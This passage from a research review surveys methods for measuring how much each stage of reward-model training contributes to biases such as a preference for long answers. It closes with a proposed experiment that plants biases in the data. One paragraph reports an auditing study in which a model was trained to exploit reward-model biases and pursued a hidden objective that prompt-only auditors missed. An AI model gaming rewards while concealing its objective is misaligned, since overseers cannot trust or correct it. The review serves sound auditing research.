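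Leaving out pretraining would produce a different kind of model, so the practical options are to swap the base model, as Christian and colleagues did, or to alter the pretraining text, as Tice and colleagues did for policy models.

Random variation affects all these comparisons. Two runs with different seeds will differ even if the stage had no effect. The experiments with T5 showed that changing only the pretraining seed can change which answers a reward model picks. A single retrained model therefore isn't enough to establish that a stage made a small contribution.

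### Estimating a stage's effect without retraining

Zhang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Who Gets Credit or Blame?*, propose a way to estimate the removal result from a record of the original run. They call the problem accountability attribution. For every update in a stage, their algorithm takes the actual change in the weights and estimates how much of it survived the updates that followed. It then adds up the surviving changes and calculates their effect on the behaviour of interest. Leaving out momentum and weight decay, which the full version includes, the estimate is

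$$\hat{\tau}_S=\nabla\gamma(\theta_K)^{\top}\sum_{t\in S}\Big[\prod_{k=t+1}^{K-1}(I-\eta_k H_k)\Big](\theta_{t+1}-\theta_t)$$

Here $S$ is the set of updates in the stage, $\theta_t$ the weights before update $t$, $\theta_K$ the final weights, $\eta_k$ the learning rate and $H_k$ the curvature of the loss. The function $\gamma$ measures the behaviour. For a reward model, $\gamma$ could be the score gap between two answers that differ only in length. The sum doesn't depend on $\gamma$, so once an auditor has calculated it, testing another bias takes little extra work.

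To validate the method, Zhang and colleagues retrained models, leaving out each stage in turn, and correlated the real effects of removing it with the estimates across test examples. The correlations were around 0.95 for three-stage training on handwritten digits. The table shows the results for harder tasks.

| Task | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hair colour in photographs of celebrities | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.84 |
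| Toxic comments, with a fine-tuned Gemma 3 | 0.86 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Disease in chest X-rays from three countries | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.74 |

They also looked for the origin of an unwanted association between hair colour and gender. They divided one training run into ten parts, used their method to score how much each part contributed to the association, and retrained without selected parts. Skipping the two highest-scoring parts lowered the model's log-likelihood for the gender label by 0.11, and skipping the part with the most negative score raised it by 0.09. So the method can find which parts of training affect a bias, at least in a small classifier.

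A high correlation doesn't show that the estimates have the right size, since halving every estimate would leave it unchanged. In the three-stage example, assuming squared error, small steps and plain gradient descent, the formula gives human tuning −0.11 instead of the true −0.18. The formula estimates the effect of skipping each update while the rest of the stage still runs, so the remaining updates make up for much of the loss, which can't happen when the whole stage is removed. For a stage that overwrites 95 percent of an old bias, the estimate would be 16 percent of the real effect. The method could therefore rank a long, thorough stage below a short one that mattered less.

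Another reason early stages are harder to measure is that the upper limit Zhang and colleagues derive for the method's error grows exponentially with the amount of training after the stage began. This is a drawback for studying web votes, which come first. The method also needs the gradients and optimizer state from every step, which developers rarely keep. Zhang and colleagues leave its use on large models as an open question, and they didn't test any reward models.

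The formula assumes stochastic gradient descent with momentum, but most language models train with AdamW, a variant of Adam. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) measured how much this kind of mismatch matters in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* They removed single examples from single training steps, retrained, and compared the true effects with estimates from two formulas, one for plain gradient descent and one they derived for AdamW. For a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, the rank correlation between estimated and true effects was 0.16 to 0.33 with the plain formula and 0.28 to 0.67 with the AdamW formula. Both formulas were less accurate at higher learning rates, and in tests on small image models, errors also built up over long training runs. Christian and colleagues trained their reward models with AdamW, so an analysis of those runs would need the AdamW formula.

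### Tracing a bias to individual training pairs

Influence functions estimate how a model would change if a particular example had less weight in training. The standard version assumes that the model has converged on a single dataset, and a reward model trained in stages does not meet that assumption. *Multi-Stage Influence Function* (Chen, Si and colleagues, 2020) extends the method to trace a fine-tuned model's predictions back to its pretraining data.

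Bae, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation*, divide training into segments and treat the curvature and average gradients as constant within each. Removing one of the $N_1$ examples in the first of two stages then changes the final weights by about

$$\frac{1}{N_1}\,e^{-\eta K H_2}\,r_1$$

where $r_1$ describes the example's effect by the end of the first stage, and $K$ and $H_2$ are the number of updates and average curvature in the second. The exponential is the same one that governs how fast an early error fades in the linear theory. In the three-stage example, the two later stages together leave 20 percent of a web-vote pair's original effect on the bias.

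This method needs only a few checkpoints, six in most of the experiments, instead of a record of every step. Bae and colleagues tested it on small image classifiers trained first on several kinds of picture and then on a new kind. It predicted the effect of removing first-stage data better than the other methods they tried. Predictions were much more reliable for groups of examples than for single examples, where every method did badly.

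A reward model's new scoring layer complicates the measurement. In *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) derived a multi-stage influence function that allows for a new output layer and ran it on a model with 3 billion parameters. The method assumes that fine-tuning changes the weights only slightly. In the two models they checked, the weights had moved by no more than 8 percent of their original size.

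The main test of the two-stage method kept the old output layer, so it doesn't show how well the method handles a new one. The task was to find the sentences that supported facts a model had learned, and the two-stage method beat the one-stage version but was far from perfect. In one example, a model wrongly answered that fortune cookies originated in China. The article the method ranked most influential explained that they aren't a tradition there and described a similar cookie from Japan. An influential text can evidently be about the right subject without supporting what the model learned.

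*Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (Min, Lee and colleagues, 2025) is the only one of these studies that tests reward models directly. The researchers trained a reward model built on Llama 3 8B on 15,000 human comparisons, after flipping 6.6 percent of the labels so that the longer answer won. They then scored each training pair by how much it had increased the model's error on a set of comparisons where the better answer was short. A randomly chosen flipped pair scored higher than a randomly chosen unflipped pair 80 percent of the time. For labels flipped to favour sycophantic answers, the figure was 71 percent. Simpler detection methods reached about 60 percent.

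The method also found labelling errors that nobody had planted. Human reviewers judged 47 of the 100 most suspect pairs in the original data to be mislabelled, compared with 13 of 100 random pairs. But the method works only for a bias that the researcher can already describe, because it needs a validation set that targets that bias. Fifty validation examples were enough if they resembled the training data, but detection of the length bias fell to 62 percent when they came from another dataset.

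Min and colleagues used a single stage of preference training, but their validation sets could be combined with a multi-stage formula like that of Bae and colleagues to show which web-vote pairs still affect a length bias after human tuning. The scores would then need to be checked by retraining. Matlin and colleagues describe a study by another team that traced toxic output in a small language model to its training documents. Dropping the most influential tenth of the documents reduced toxicity by no more than 10 percent. Dropping half reduced it by a third but made the model noticeably worse at predicting text. Suppressing individual tokens worked much better, because most of the documents identified as influential were harmless apart from a few words.

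### Comparing the models' internals

Other methods detect changes inside the model. A crosscoder is a small network that learns one dictionary of features to reconstruct the internal activations of two models. Each feature has a separate output vector for each model. If a feature's vector for the later model is close to zero, training has removed or suppressed that feature.

*Reviving Your MNEME* (2025) used a crosscoder to look for side effects of fine-tuning, running about 200 million tokens of unrelated text through each model before and after it was fine-tuned. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) compared models from different families, including Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 3 8B, and tested whether a feature mattered by changing its strength and observing the output. Such comparisons could help explain why reward models built on different families keep different values.

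It is less clear whether crosscoders can follow a modest bias through a late training stage. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) found that training on a narrow subject is easy to detect with a simple comparison of activations, but *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) argues that existing crosscoders aren't sensitive enough to recover the subtle changes that fine-tuning makes. Unlike narrow training data, human preference data cover many subjects, and training on them may change the scoring layer more than the features below it.

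Reward models allow a simpler internal test because the score is usually a weighted sum of the last layer's activations. At each checkpoint, a researcher can find the direction that separates long answers from short ones, as Fein and colleagues did for their linear correction, and multiply it by the scoring layer's weights. The result is the number of points the model gives for each unit of length. Comparing this number across checkpoints would show whether training changed how the score depends on length. Finding the direction alone proves little, because almost any language model will represent length somehow.

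These comparisons show what changed between two checkpoints, so they have the same limits as the before-and-after tests. None of them shows by itself which stage caused the final bias.

### Predicting the change from the data

If researchers could predict a bias from the training data, they could compare possible stages without training any of them. *Where Do LLM Values Come From?* tried this on OLMo 3 and several other policies. For DPO, the researchers ran the preferred and rejected answers through the pre-DPO model and averaged the difference between their activations. They also built a direction for each value from example answers that expressed it. The closer the average difference was to a value's direction, the more they expected that value to rise. They repeated the test with loss gradients and text embeddings, which are numerical summaries of meaning from a separate model.

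Most predictions correlated positively with the actual changes in how values ranked. Activations worked better for DPO, while embeddings worked better for supervised fine-tuning on broad datasets. Embeddings missed the loss of safety-related values after training on buggy code because the coding prompts looked harmless, but activations predicted this loss moderately well. Using one percent of a dataset gave about the same predictions as using all of it.

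The researchers nevertheless describe the overall results as somewhat inconclusive. Many of the values move with refusals, so a method that predicts only whether refusals will increase can appear to predict dozens of values. The predictions also failed for some stages. For example, OLMo 3 became less safe after training on the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF, even though the preferred answers in that data were safer than the rejected ones. Before this training, the model's own answers were already safer than both.

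That failure may not affect scalar reward models, which don't write answers. The average difference between better and worse answers is also closer to what a reward model learns from under the Bradley-Terry loss, although a prediction should give more weight to pairs that the current model ranks wrongly. Even then, this method predicts which values will rise relative to others, not by how many reward points. It could help a developer choose which stages to test, but it couldn't measure their contributions.

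### Looking for a bias that ordinary tests miss

If later training has only masked a bias, every method that relies on the ordinary test will produce the wrong result. Varying the prompts is the simplest precaution.

A stronger test is to retrain the finished model and a control on a small amount of biased data, much as Liu and colleagues did with 40 examples, and compare how quickly the bias appears in each. Removing the bias with an unlearning method can't replace this comparison. Matlin and colleagues point to studies in which training on other, independent facts brought back knowledge that unlearning had suppressed.

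In an exercise at Anthropic, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues tested how well people can find a hidden fault in a model when they don't know what to look for (*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, 2025). They trained a language model on invented documents about the biases of reward models, such as rating recipes higher when they include chocolate. They then trained it to exploit some of these biases, and it also began exploiting others that appeared only in the documents. Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective. The three teams with access to its weights and training data all found it. The fourth team, which could only send the model prompts, did not.

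The exercise suggests that prompts alone may not be enough for an audit. It can't show whether the weights or the data helped more, because the same teams had both. The training documents also named the biases, so teams could find them by searching the data. Forum votes contain no such descriptions, and a length bias in a real reward model would appear in the data only as a pattern across many ordinary pairs.

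### A protocol for a three-stage reward model

The following design would measure persistence directly, and a university laboratory could run it. It uses two base models of about 3 billion parameters from different families, and fully fine-tunes them because LoRA might limit what later training can correct. The stages use 800,000 web-vote pairs, 100,000 human comparisons and 100,000 AI-labelled comparisons. The AI labels are made once and reused in every run, so that no reward model can influence its own later data.

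The researchers plant two biases in the web votes. The first favors longer answers. They flip the label in 40 percent of the pairs where the shorter answer won, so if the longer answer originally won 55 percent of the time, it now wins 73 percent. The second favors British spelling, a feature that later data seldom test. They convert all answers to American spelling, then rewrite the winning answer in British spelling in 5 percent of the pairs. The control votes have the same number of flipped labels and rewritten answers, chosen without regard to length or to which answer won, so both sets are equally noisy.

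| Stages, in order | Seeds per base model | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Biased votes, human, AI | 20 | Main run |
| Control votes, human, AI | 20 | Control for persistence |
| Human, AI | 5 | Effect of removing web votes |
| Biased votes, AI | 5 | Effect of removing human tuning |
| AI | 5 | Completes the Shapley calculation |
| Biased votes, AI, human | 5 | Effect of order |

Each seed sets the scoring layer's initial weights and the order of the data. Saved checkpoints supply the remaining combinations of stages. For pairs of about 1,200 tokens, one pass over the web votes should take roughly half a day on one Nvidia H100 processor, so training every model in the table should take about 640 processor-hours for each base model, not counting testing.

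After every stage, the researchers score the same 1,000 pairs of answers for each bias. In the length pairs, one answer is padded without adding any detail, and in the spelling pairs only the spelling differs. They divide the average score gap within these pairs by the model's typical gap between good and bad answers. They then repeat the test with prompts that look like forum posts. They also train the finished main and control models on 50 biased pairs to see which acquires the bias faster. Finally, they have each finished model choose the best of 64 answers from a policy, which shows whether a remaining bias is large enough to affect what users would read. Exhaustive token search on the same checkpoints would also test for inherited values and take little extra work.

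The main result is the share of the planted bias that survives:

$$R=\frac{b_{\text{biased, final}}-b_{\text{control, final}}}{b_{\text{biased, after votes}}-b_{\text{control, after votes}}}$$

In the three-stage example, $R$ would be 0.2. Suppose the planted difference is about 0.85 after the votes, so about 0.17 should remain at the end, and the measured bias varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.1. With five seeds per run, the margin of error on the surviving difference would be about 0.15, nearly as large as the difference itself. With twenty seeds per run, it would be about 0.06.

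The researchers should fix the criteria before training:

| Outcome | Result required |
|---|---|
| Persists | The 95 percent interval for $R$ lies above 0.1 |
| Compounds | The interval lies above 1 |
| Washes out | The interval lies below 0.1, also with forum-style prompts, and the biased model relearns no faster than the control |
| Masked | The interval lies below 0.1 on the ordinary test, but the bias returns with forum-style prompts or the biased model relearns faster |

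Any other result would be inconclusive and call for more seeds. In theory, $R$ should be much lower for length than for British spelling, because many of the answers in the human and AI comparisons differ in length and few differ in spelling. If both biases faded equally, the amount of later training would matter more than its content. If the length bias survived as well as the spelling bias, the linear account would be missing something important.
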